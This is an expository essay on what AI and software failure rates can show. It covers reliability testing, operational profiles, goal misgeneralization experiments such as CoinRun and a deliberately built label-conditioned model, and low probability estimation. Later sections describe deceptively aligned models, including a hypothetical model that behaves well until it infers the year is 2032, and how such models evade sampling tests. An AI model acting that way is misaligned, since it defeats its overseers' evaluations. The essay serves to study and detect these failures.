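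A defect count cannot replace a failure rate, because faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 percent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put the share of such faults at about one third in some large systems. With either figure, a team could fix many of these faults without users noticing, while fixing one fault that often causes failures could prevent most of the failures users meet.

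The conditions of use also determine which comparisons are fair. In an invented example, a robotaxi company reports three crashes per million miles and wants to compare this rate with that of human drivers in the same county.

| Area | Human crashes per million miles | Share of human miles | Share of robotaxi miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 6 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Suburbs | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
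| Motorway | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

The robotaxi's crash rate is 43 percent above the county average for human drivers, which is 2.1 crashes per million miles, but most of its miles are in the city centre. If humans drove the same mix of areas, they would have 4.8 crashes per million miles, and the robotaxi would have about 38 percent fewer. An adjustment for time of day works the same way. Either adjustment can also make the company's record look worse, if its cars mostly use quiet streets or drive at quiet hours. The analyst needs human crashes and human mileage for each area and hour, and finer divisions leave fewer crashes in each cell for estimating a rate.

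### Restricting and revising the conditions

An operator can sometimes ensure that the stated conditions hold by refusing to run the system in any others. In automated driving, the operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. It might cover certain streets in dry weather below a certain speed.

In warehouse B, the robot drops a box in 2.36 percent of trips. If a rule barred it from driving on wet floors, two thirds of the remaining trips would be in clear aisles and one third would involve crossing robots, and the failure rate would fall to 0.40 percent. The same rule would lower the rate in warehouse A from 0.38 to 0.18 percent. Both warehouses would then have the same operational design domain, but the robot would still fail more than twice as often in B. Zhao and colleagues describe the domain as an operational profile without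 an explicit distribution, meaning that it specifies which scenarios can occur but not how often.

A domain does set a ceiling on the failure rate. No mixture of clear aisles and crossing robots can have a failure rate above 1 percent, the rate when another robot crosses. This ceiling would be valuable to an evaluator who couldn't predict the mixture, but finding it requires knowing the failure probability in the domain's worst scenario, and a real domain contains far too many scenarios to check each one.

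Enforcement also depends on recognizing when the system is about to leave the domain. If the robot in warehouse B fails to notice one wet floor in ten and drives on, its failure rate is 0.62 percent instead of 0.40. A boundary on a map is easy to enforce, but a limit on weather is harder because fog can arrive when a car is already on the road.

Where restriction isn't enough, engineers can monitor use and revise the profile. The National Academies call service in the field the best test information because it is real use, often extensive, and free apart from the cost of collecting data. Their report *Reliability Growth* (2015) recommends that the US Department of Defense track the field performance of systems whose design, materials, manufacturing or suppliers changed after operational testing, and use the data in later purchases. A language model developer can get similar information by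 replaying recorded traffic through a new version.

An evaluator who has kept a separate failure rate for each category of scenario can calculate the overall rate for a revised profile without new tests, by multiplying the old failure rates by the new weights, as in the comparison of the two warehouses. But the failure rate within a category may change too. "Wet floor" might mean a few drops in warehouse A and a large puddle in warehouse B, in which case the figure of 0.2 measured in A would be wrong for B. The evaluator can split the category by depth of water, but only after realizing that depth matters.

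Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that one could not test a program in one environment and use the standard statistical models to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software. A mechanical engineer can test a part under more load than it will ever carry and conclude that it will survive ordinary use. But software failures tend to come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program that passes a demanding test can still fail under easier conditions. For the same reason, two operational profiles that look alike may produce quite different failure rates.

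Revision must also account for changes to the software. In most models, a repair removes a fault and adds none, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a system. An update may make the old failure rates out of date even if the old weights are still right.

### How much reliability testing can demonstrate

Even with a perfect profile, testing cannot in practice confirm extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. Running ten copies would cut the wait to 114,155 years, and running 10,000 would cut it to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli say the cost of such systems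 rarely allows more than ten.

They also examined whether engineers could reach the target sooner by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, removing the first six bugs reduced the chance of failure per input from 0.98 to about 0.0008. The fitted trend implied that the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. This calculation favors the method, because it assumes that the trend continues through many orders of magnitude for which nobody has data.

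The testing time needed depends on how often the system receives an input. Butler and Finelli assume ten inputs per second for a flight controller. If a system received one input a month, and testers could try ten a second, testing to the same requirement would take only 16 days. At one input an hour, it would take about 32 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which updates a prior belief in light of evidence. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started out with no particular belief about its failure rate. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

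R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another ten hours is 99 percent, another 1,000 hours 50 percent, and another 9,000 hours 10 percent. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, a system must already have run for a billion. An observer who starts out confident can finish confident after much less testing, but mostly because of the starting belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

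They explicitly set aside doubts about whether the tests represent operational use, so any error in the profile would add to these limits. They also did not deny that very reliable software exists. Telephone switches in the US reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, but their operators learned this from years of use.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the argument's basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment and the failure test could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had claimed only that each kind of evidence can support reliability claims up to some limit, which depends on the system and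 the budget. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 takes a similar position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the most critical class of software, but recognizes how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

These limits still allow more modest claims. About 30,000 runs without a failure are needed to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, and that many runs is often feasible in simulation.

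### Failure per scenario in automated driving

Developers of self-driving cars often test selected dangerous situations instead of accumulating ordinary miles. Zhao and colleagues argue that this practice lacks a statistical basis, because covering many situations does not establish how often the car will fail. They propose using the probability of failure per scenario, which is the failure rate p when each fully specified scenario either causes a failure or doesn't.

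To estimate the failure rate from selected tests, the evaluator divides the domain into classes of scenario, such as merging within a given range of speeds, and combines their failure rates as in the warehouse example. If dangerous cases are over-represented within a class, the evaluator uses importance sampling to estimate that class's rate.

Zhao and colleagues also compare how well the two kinds of testing make a car safer, and find that neither is always better. Suppose that a car has one fault, which affects one scenario in 50 within a single class, and that the fault is repaired perfectly if testing finds it. (The numbers in this example are invented, but the formulas are from the paper.) With 10,000 tests and 100 classes, testing by class gives each class 100 tests and misses the fault with probability 0.98^100, or 13 percent. If the class makes up a thousandth of real driving, testing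 at random from the profile misses the fault 82 percent of the time. If the class makes up a tenth of real driving, random testing almost never misses it, while the figure for testing by class is still 13 percent. Missing the fault is also more serious in this second case, because it causes a failure in one of every 500 scenarios on the road, a hundred times as many as in the first.

Most such tests take place in simulation, so Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity to check whether a simulator gives the right failure rate. A simulator passes if its estimate falls within a tolerance ε of the estimate from real driving, with probability at least 1 − α.

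In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The probability of agreement within two percentage points is 83 percent, below the required 95. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises it to 91 percent, but more simulation cannot remove the simulator's bias or the error from having only 500 road scenarios. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and just meets the requirement.

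Zhao and colleagues then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a near-miss rate between 2.7 and 3.0 percent. To apply this result to the road, they have to widen the interval by the two-point tolerance on each side, to 0.7 to 5.0 percent with 90 percent confidence. The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower interval of about 2.1 to 4.7 percent at the same confidence, so the simulation added nothing. They present the example as a demonstration of feasibility and say that a smaller tolerance would make the result more useful. But reducing the tolerance requires more of the road data that simulation was supposed to save.

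The measure also compares only the overall rates. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can match the failure rate on the road while producing very different failures. A simulator that exaggerated failures in rain and missed failures at junctions could match the overall rate in one city and be badly wrong in a drier one.

### Agents without a stable profile

A telephone exchange or a robotaxi has a fairly definite job, but a general-purpose agent, such as a language model that operates a computer, does whatever its users ask. They may use it to book travel one month and to repair databases the next, partly because its abilities have improved. Critics can therefore accept everything above and still object that such an agent has no stable operational profile, so the "stated conditions of use" for its failure rate will not hold for long.

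Reliability engineers can reply that products with very varied users are nothing new. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, dealt with broad variation among AT&T's customers by separating how a customer has configured a system from how the customer uses it, and reducing the combinations to a manageable set of test environments. TMAP's *Statistical usage, Operational profiles and Load profiles*, a guide for software testers, advises making a separate profile for each type of user who behaves differently, such as the school pupils, adult consumers and business users of an internet bank. A company could likewise split a general-purpose agent into a travel assistant, an invoice processor and a coding tool, and test each under its own profile.

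One strength of this reply is that the overall mix of tasks no longer has to be stable. If the travel assistant fails once in 1,000 tasks and the invoice processor once in 10,000, a sudden increase in travel bookings changes the company's total number of failures but leaves both rates correct. Each customer can also use the rate for the product they bought.

This view requires more testing, though. If a developer has to show that each of 20 products has a failure rate below one in 10,000, it needs about 600,000 runs without a failure instead of 30,000, unless there is a good reason to think that evidence from one product applies to another. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that results carry over between environments, which suggests that such reasons will be hard to find.

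The split also has to exist in the product. An invoice processor that can only read invoices and write to one ledger has something close to an operational design domain. If it is a general agent told to handle only invoices, its domain holds only as long as the agent or a filter recognizes every request outside it, and requests in ordinary language are much harder to sort than locations on a map. The reply therefore works best for agents whose tools and inputs the developer has actually restricted, and does little for an agent that people buy because it will attempt anything.

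## The view that the rate is silent about goal misgeneralization

An agent can work in exactly the conditions its evaluator described and still have a proxy goal. Critics of failure rates argue that a low rate is no evidence against this possibility. Their argument has four steps:

1. A proxy goal survives training when the scenarios in which it does badly are rare or absent there, because training then has little or nothing to correct.
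2. Evaluators often model P on the training distribution, so those scenarios are rare or absent in P too.
3. The failure rate weights each scenario by its probability under P, so the agent's behaviour in those scenarios hardly affects the rate.
4. An agent with a proxy goal can therefore have as low a failure rate as an agent with the intended one.

Most of this argument is arithmetic, but the claim that P resembles the training distribution depends on how evaluators choose test scenarios. Uesato and colleagues drew theirs from the distribution on which their agents had trained, which is convenient when one simulator is used for both training and testing. An operational profile built from records of real use, as Musa recommended, may contain scenarios that training lacked, so the argument is weaker against a rate based on such a profile.

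### The coin game

The standard evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent ran past the coin it was supposed to collect. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues, describes the experiment. The agent saw only the screen's pixels and earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right.

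When the researchers moved the coin to random places for the test, the agent sometimes ran into it, but only by accident. In recordings on the web page *coinrun videos*, the agent still dodges monsters and obstacles on its way to the end of the level, and the run eventually times out with a reward of zero. A correct failure test would flag such a run only if the evaluator had moved the coin.

The researchers also varied how often the coin moved during training, placing it at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels for different agents. They then tested every agent with the coin placed at random in all levels. Moving the coin in 2 percent of training levels cut the share of runs in which the agent went to the end without it to about a third. Small moves were also enough for one agent in the recordings, which trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level and learned to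 collect it wherever it was.

This is encouraging for people who train agents, but it doesn't help someone testing the original agent, because adding moved coins to the training levels changes the agent. Adding them to the test levels changes only the measured failure rate. If levels with moved coins make up 2 percent of the test, the rate can rise by at most two percentage points.

If P never moves the coin, no statistical method can detect the failure from the rate. A second agent that is equally good at jumping and dodging, but seeks the coin, would collect it just as often in every level that P can produce. So f(x) is the same for both agents wherever P(x) is above zero, and levels where P(x) is zero don't affect the failure rate. The two rates would be equal even if an evaluator made a billion runs or gave the hardest levels a thousand times their usual weight.

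Importance sampling would not change the estimate, even with a proposal distribution that moves the coin in half of the levels, because the failures this causes all have a weight of zero. Someone watching the runs would still notice the problem. Adaptive stress testing would never move the coin, because the nominal model gives that a probability of zero.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related theorem about systems that answer questions. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers want its honest best guess, even about things they can't check, such as whether the sun was shining. The system could instead learn to give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. As long as their judgments are correct, both policies earn the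 same reward. According to the theorem, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. It is about training, but a tester who sees only the same behaviour in the same situations has no more evidence than the trainer had.

Researchers have also built a language model that fails in this way. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on transcripts of two invented characters responding to multiple-choice questions, each of which could be labeled A or B. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about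 half the time.

Next, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent under label A but fell from 40 percent to zero under label B, although the questions were the same. An evaluator who tested only under label A would report that the failure rate had dropped from 60 to 37 percent. In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks dated 2025 improved the model on those tasks but not on tasks dated 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve it on 2027 tasks. An evaluator who always sampled last year's tasks would keep missing the failure.

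The experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows that a test can miss such a failure completely. But they put both characters into the model on purpose, so the experiment is no evidence that ordinary training produces such a failure.

### Distinguishing scenarios and a theorem

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the argument a mathematical form. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze. Its intended goal is to reach a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually lies. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Its return in a scenario is the total reward it earns there on average under the intended goal, with later rewards counting for less. The researchers scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and they sort scenarios by how the two goals relate:

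- A scenario is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example.
- A scenario is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

The words "at least one" matter because a mouse heading for the corner may come across the cheese on the way. If two routes to the corner are equally short and the cheese lies on one of them, the maze is distinguishing, but a mouse with the proxy goal will sometimes get the cheese. So an agent with a proxy goal won't necessarily fail in every distinguishing scenario, just as the CoinRun agent sometimes ran into the coin.

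Let α be the share of distinguishing scenarios in training and β their share in deployment, with α smaller than β. All other scenarios are non-distinguishing. Since training rarely finds a perfect policy, the theorem assumes only that it finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 then states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and satisfies both of these conditions:

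V(π; training) ≥ V\*(training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < V\*(deployment) − β · C

Here V is the policy's average return under the intended goal, and V\* is the best average return any policy can achieve on the same distribution.

The proof constructs a policy π that does what is best for the proxy goal in every scenario, and in distinguishing scenarios does so in a way that loses more than C. In non-distinguishing scenarios it loses nothing, by definition. In training, distinguishing scenarios make up a share α of the total and the policy can lose at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most α and therefore at most ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of scenarios, so its average loss is more than β · C. If α and ε are both 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the policy is within 0.01 of the best return in training and more than 0.45 below it in deployment.

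If α is zero, the theorem holds even when ε is zero, so a policy with the proxy goal can be exactly optimal in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the original coin game is such a case. Better optimization would not have helped there, because the proxy goal caused no errors on the training levels.

The theorem applies to failure rates if a success has a return of 1 and a failure has a return of 0, since the average return is then 1 − p. On a nominal distribution with the same share α as training, the policy's failure rate is at most α above the lowest rate any agent could achieve. A test too short to detect a difference of α can't distinguish this policy from the best possible one.

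Theorem 1 shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined this in three maze games, with shares of distinguishing scenarios ranging from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse learned to head for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10 percent of them. The threshold was similar in a game where the agent needs keys to open chests and the proxy goal is to collect keys. In the remaining game the cheese usually lay on a dish, and about 1 percent of mazes with the two apart was enough for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese. (The researchers also prove that an idealized form of training, which minimizes the worst shortfall over all distributions of scenarios, would rule out the policy in Theorem 1.)

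These thresholds weaken the argument somewhat, because they are high enough for the failure to show up in testing. If a mouse trained with the cheese moved in 1 percent of mazes still heads for the corner, 10,000 test runs on the same distribution will include about 100 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse will probably miss it in most of them. Its failure rate will be up to one percentage point higher than that of an equally skilled mouse with the right goal. The evaluator only has to count failures, which is easier than correcting the behaviour in training with such a weak signal. But the evaluator might still mistake the extra failures for a lack of skill, especially because some mazes in these experiments have no solution and even the best agent fails in them.

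### When the agent with the wrong goal looks safer

An invented example shows how a failure rate can rank two agents in the wrong order. Agent A has the intended goal and fails 0.2 percent of the time in every scenario. Agent B has a proxy goal. It is more skilful than A and fails only 0.1 percent of the time in ordinary scenarios, but it fails 95 percent of the time in distinguishing ones. If distinguishing scenarios have a share α in P, B's failure rate is

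p = (1 − α) · 0.001 + α · 0.95

| Share of distinguishing scenarios in P | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200% | 0.100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.200% | 0.101% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.200% | 0.195% |
| 0.105% | 0.200% | 0.200% |
| 1% | 0.200% | 1.05% |
| 10% | 0.200% | 9.59% |

When one scenario in 100,000 is distinguishing, B fails about half as often as A. Once the share rises above about 0.105 percent, B fails more often than A. If the share is one in 100,000 in the test and one in ten in use, an evaluator who chooses B for its lower failure rate will get an agent that fails 48 times as often as A.

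Longer tests are an inefficient way to discover the problem. At a share of one in 100,000, only about one in 106 of B's failures comes from the proxy goal. Even an evaluator who knew that B fails in exactly 0.1 percent of ordinary scenarios would need about 43 million runs to show that the overall rate is higher. An evaluator who investigated the cause of each failure, which the rate leaves out, would find one due to the proxy goal after about 105,000 runs on average.

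Defenders of failure rates can reply that if distinguishing scenarios really make up only one in 100,000 in use, B is the safer agent and the rate ranks the two correctly. This is right if all failures are equally harmful. But Koch and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do arbitrarily badly at the intended one. If a failure due to the proxy goal does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary failure, B's expected harm per run is about five times A's, even though B fails half as often. The factor of 1,000 is invented, and we can't estimate it from CoinRun, where the agent loses only a game. An evaluator could average harm instead of failures, but would then need a good estimate of α, because nearly all of B's expected harm comes from distinguishing scenarios.

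### How much a low rate rules out

It does not follow that a low rate is never evidence about an agent's goal. Let m be the agent's average failure probability within the distinguishing scenarios of P, and m₀ its average in all the others. Then

p = (1 − α) · m₀ + α · m ≥ α · m

and so m ≤ p/α. If an agent fails once in a million runs and one scenario in 1,000 is distinguishing, it fails in at most 0.1 percent of distinguishing scenarios. Agent B, which fails in 95 percent of them, could not have such a low rate. If one scenario in 10,000 is distinguishing, the bound is 1 percent, which is still informative. If the share is one in a million, the bound is 100 percent and excludes nothing.

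The rate therefore places no limit on how often the agent fails in distinguishing scenarios if and only if α is no larger than p. In that case the agent could fail in all of them, and failures elsewhere would make up the rest of p. The critics' claim holds however low the rate is if α is zero, but if α is small and positive, it holds only until p drops below α.

In practice, evaluators know only an upper bound on p. After n runs without a failure, the 95 percent bound is about 3/n, which makes the bound on m about 3/(nα). The product nα is the expected number of distinguishing scenarios in the test. Three million runs with α at one in 1,000 include about 3,000 of them. Running the agent only in 3,000 distinguishing scenarios drawn from P would give the same 0.1 percent bound on m. The other 2,997,000 runs help measure the agent's skill in ordinary scenarios, but they do not help detect the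 proxy goal. If the expected number of distinguishing scenarios is three or fewer, a test without failures gives no bound on m.

The value of α also determines how much a test without failures should change someone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the agent has the intended goal and never fails, or that it has a proxy goal and fails in 95 percent of distinguishing scenarios and in no others. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the probability of the proxy goal falls from 50 to about 5 percent if α is one in 1,000, but only to about 49 percent if α is one in 100,000. If α is zero, it stays at 50 percent.

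The bound also applies only to the mixture of distinguishing scenarios that P contains. Suppose the coin is moved in one of every 1,000 levels in P, but never more than a few steps from the end, where an agent running to the right will often hit it by accident. A low average failure rate on the levels with a moved coin would not show that the agent collects coins from ledges far from its path. The same problem arises with general bounds for distribution shift.

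### Why the share is hard to know

To use the bound, an evaluator has to know α, which depends on the agent's proxy goal. An evaluator who already knew that goal would hardly need the bound, since they could test the agent in scenarios where the goal leads to failure.

Even watching an agent fail may not be enough to identify its proxy goal. The CoinRun agent seemed to be heading for the end of the level. In the later version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. However, the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. "Go to the end wall" and "move right" produce the same behaviour in every ordinary level, but they have different distinguishing scenarios, so each has its own α. If a level ended on the left,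 with the coin at the wall, an agent that sought the wall would succeed and one that moved right would fail.

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. An evaluator might have listed both "yellow things" and "gems" as possible goals, but the training rewards fit both equally well, so the preference came from the learning system's biases.

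Scenarios can be difficult to classify even for people who choose the proxy goal themselves. In the game with keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe levels with three keys and ten chests as only "approximately non-distinguishing". An agent that collects every key there will do well, but perhaps not quite as well as possible.

Another approach is to ask a language model what might go wrong. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 Turbo records of an agent training in mazes with the cheese in the upper right corner. In 80 percent of queries, it pointed out that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location. Newer models would probably do better, but this is one of the simplest possible cases. GPT-4 Turbo also named other potential flaws, which the researchers could set aside because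 earlier experiments had shown which proxy goal such an agent learns. An evaluator without that knowledge would have to calculate α for every proxy goal on the list and use the smallest value, which gives the weakest bound. The bound would still not cover a proxy goal missing from the list.

The evaluator also cannot count on the agent to signal that a scenario is unusual. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a better-trained agent for help when it was uncertain about its next action. The agent rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, usually after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked considerably better than asking when uncertain.

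To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs to determine when the agent should get help. The program that received the screen image triggered help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal representation of the screen triggered help less often with the coin present (6.1 percent) than without it (13.4 percent), and tended to do so near ledges. The researchers suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, an evaluator who monitored the agent's confidence to find distinguishing scenarios would have missed these.

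Behaviour outside training is sometimes predictable, however. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Most trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training did not require consistent choices between such pairs. Yet object scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would more often reach first in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage of training also tended to persist after the second.

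Brown and Young then built a simple model that predicts these choices with good accuracy from an agent's training history alone. An evaluator could use such a model to work out which proxy goals are likely, and therefore which scenarios to look for. But the researchers developed it with data from 298 agents running outside their training distribution, and a failure rate on the training distribution doesn't include that kind of evidence. It is also unclear how far such findings carry over between tasks. In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, whereas the agent that trained on yellow gems chose the yellow star over the red gem.

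## The view that a wider distribution can repair the estimate

Some researchers accept that a failure rate can miss a proxy goal when the distribution P is narrow, so they widen P. For example, an evaluator who had moved the coin in a few percent of test levels would soon have noticed that the CoinRun agent ignored it. How wide P must be depends on how tightly a failure rate measured under one distribution bounds the rate under another.

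### What one rate implies about another

Suppose an agent has failure rate p under the nominal distribution P, and people then use it under a deployment distribution P′, where its failure rate is p′. If no scenario is more than M times as likely under P′ as under P, then

p′ = Σ P′(x) · f(x) ≤ Σ M · P(x) · f(x) = M · p

When the robot moves from warehouse A to warehouse B, wet floors become ten times as likely, the largest increase of any condition, so M is 10. The bound on the robot's failure rate in B is 3.8 percent, and the actual rate is 2.36 percent. The two would be equal only if every failure happened on a wet floor.

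For an agent that fails once in 110,000 runs, like the simulated humanoid, an M of 1,000 allows a failure rate of up to about 0.9 percent, and an M of 110,000 allows the agent to fail every time. Mild shifts can produce values this large if the agent acts over many steps. Suppose a scenario consists of 100 independent disturbances, and the shift makes a strong push 10 percent more likely at each step. A run with a strong push at every step then becomes 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times as likely, and the bound on this agent's failure rate rises to 12.5 percent.

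M depends only on the scenario whose probability grows most. Relative entropy measures the shift as an average over P′ instead, in units called nats:

D(P′‖P) = Σ P′(x) · ln(P′(x) / P(x))

It is zero if the two distributions are the same. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that relative entropy cannot increase when the same procedure is applied to draws from both distributions. Here the procedure is to run the agent and record only whether it failed, so

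p′ · ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) ≤ D(P′‖P)

The left-hand side is the relative entropy between the two yes-or-no results. If p is one in a million and the shift is one nat, p′ can be as high as about 9.5 percent. One nat is not an extreme shift, since the move from warehouse A to warehouse B is already about a third of a nat. Making the agent a thousand times as reliable under P, with a failure rate of one in a billion, lowers the bound for the same shift only to 5.9 percent.

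Neither bound helps with scenarios that P gives zero weight. If such a scenario can occur in deployment, M and the relative entropy are both infinite, and p′ can be anything. This happened in the original coin game, where the coin never changed position during training.

But the evaluator can measure the failure rate under a wider distribution, W. If no deployment scenario is more than M times as likely under P′ as under W, the agent's failure rate in deployment is at most M times its rate under W. For example, W might move the coin in 2 percent of levels, to one of 100 equally likely positions. If deployment always puts the coin in one of those positions and changes nothing else, M is 5,000. To guarantee a failure rate below 1 percent in deployment, the rate under W has to be below two in a million, and showing that takes about 1.5 million runs without a failure. An agent that always seeks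 the coin but sometimes falls off a ledge would probably not pass.

With only 100 positions, testing each one about 300 times would take much less work. A wide distribution becomes attractive when there are too many scenarios to list. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 different 20-word messages, and if W draws each word at random, each message has a probability of about one in 10^94. If deployment might consist mostly of one message, M is close to 10^94, and no feasible number of test runs could show that the failure rate under W is small enough. The proposal therefore needs a way to estimate probabilities that are far too small to measure by sampling.

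### Giving every possible input some weight

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this task low probability estimation. The evaluator has to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when the inputs come from a formally specified distribution, even if random sampling would never produce such an output. For a language model, the scenario is the input.

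The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests using low probability estimation against deceptive alignment, which it treats as a special case of distribution shift. A deceptively aligned model looks for clues that it has been deployed, so the evaluator would construct a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input that could occur in deployment. The evaluator would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe under that distribution.

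The estimate can be very small and still be useful. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a deceptive model will probably misjudge its situation occasionally and act on its real goal during a test. A benign model has no such goal, and catastrophic actions are too complex for it to take by accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deceptive model makes this mistake once in 10^12 inputs and the benign model accidentally causes a catastrophe once in 10^30. No sampling test would distinguish the two models, but an estimate could, even if it were wrong by a factor of a million.

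This works only with a very strict definition of catastrophe. The centre calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. It counts a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic. If the definition included ordinary accidents, a benign model might fail on one in 10,000 inputs, and the deceptive model's additional failures, at one in 10^12, would be too small a difference to detect. The bound p/α required failures to be rare for the same reason. Most of the goal misgeneralization that researchers have observed would not meet the definition. An agent that runs past a coin does no great harm, and agents with the right goal also fail in that game fairly often.

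Some failures call for low probability estimation even without widening P. A model might act catastrophically at random, without looking for clues. If it did so once in a million inputs, a test of 10,000 inputs would miss it 99 times out of 100, while a billion uses would include about a thousand catastrophes. The centre mentions this possibility in a footnote. In this case the training distribution is wide enough, and the only difficulty is that the test covers far fewer inputs than deployment.

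#### The model that waits for 2032

In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that, whenever it receives an input, tries to work out the current year from the dates on any newspaper articles in it. The model behaves exactly as its developers want until the year is 2032, and then does something completely different.

If the evaluator only changed the dates on old articles, an intelligent model would probably infer from the rest of the news that it was being tested. The evaluator cannot write convincing news from 2032 because nobody knows, for instance, who will be president. Hilton suggests randomising the details that the evaluator cannot fill in. Most of the resulting articles will fail the model's checks, but a few may pass by chance. If the model checks three details, and a random choice passes each check one time in a thousand, about one input in a billion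 will pass all three and trigger the model. The evaluator might never see such an input, but an algorithm that examined the model's internal workings could find the three checks, work out what would happen if all three passed at once, and estimate how often they would.

One audience member asked why the probability of catastrophe under an ordinary distribution should represent the probability under a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them, faces the same problem of finding plausible situations, though he was unsure whether this was a very good answer. The difficulty isn't peculiar to his method, but an evaluator still has to solve it. Another listener doubted that anyone would think of the right triggers, and gave the human taste for ice cream as an outcome nobody would have predicted.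 Hilton's example avoids this problem because the evaluator already suspects that the date matters and only needs help with the details.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, discusses the same difficulty in an appendix and describes two rough ways to build a wide distribution. One is to add noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, the distribution becomes uniform and contains every catastrophic input, but nearly all of its inputs are gibberish, and the catastrophic ones among them may look nothing like those that would occur in use. The other is to have a red team, a group that tries to provoke bad behaviour, design a random process for generating realistic inputs. Even if the team never finds a catastrophic input by running the process, the process might still have a small probability of producing one, which the evaluator would estimate.

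The appendix concedes that these methods will not detect every deceptive model. A model might know that it will one day receive a particular input that offers a good opportunity, and the red team might not know about that input or be able to construct it.

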